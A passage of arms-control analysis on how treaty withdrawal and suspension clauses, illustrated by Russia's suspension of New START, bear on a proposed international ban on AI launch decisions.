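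The usual withdrawal clause offers some protection against linkage to other disputes. New START, like several older treaties, let a member leave only because of "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject. On a strict reading, a chip embargo or an arms sale to Taiwan would not qualify as grounds for leaving a ban on AI launch decisions. But each government decides for itself what qualifies, and Russia avoided the clause by suspending New START, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, but inspections did not resume. Negotiators could specify in a new ban that disputes over trade, technology or territory are not grounds for suspending it. A government could still suspend the ban over such a dispute, but only by openly breaking the agreement.
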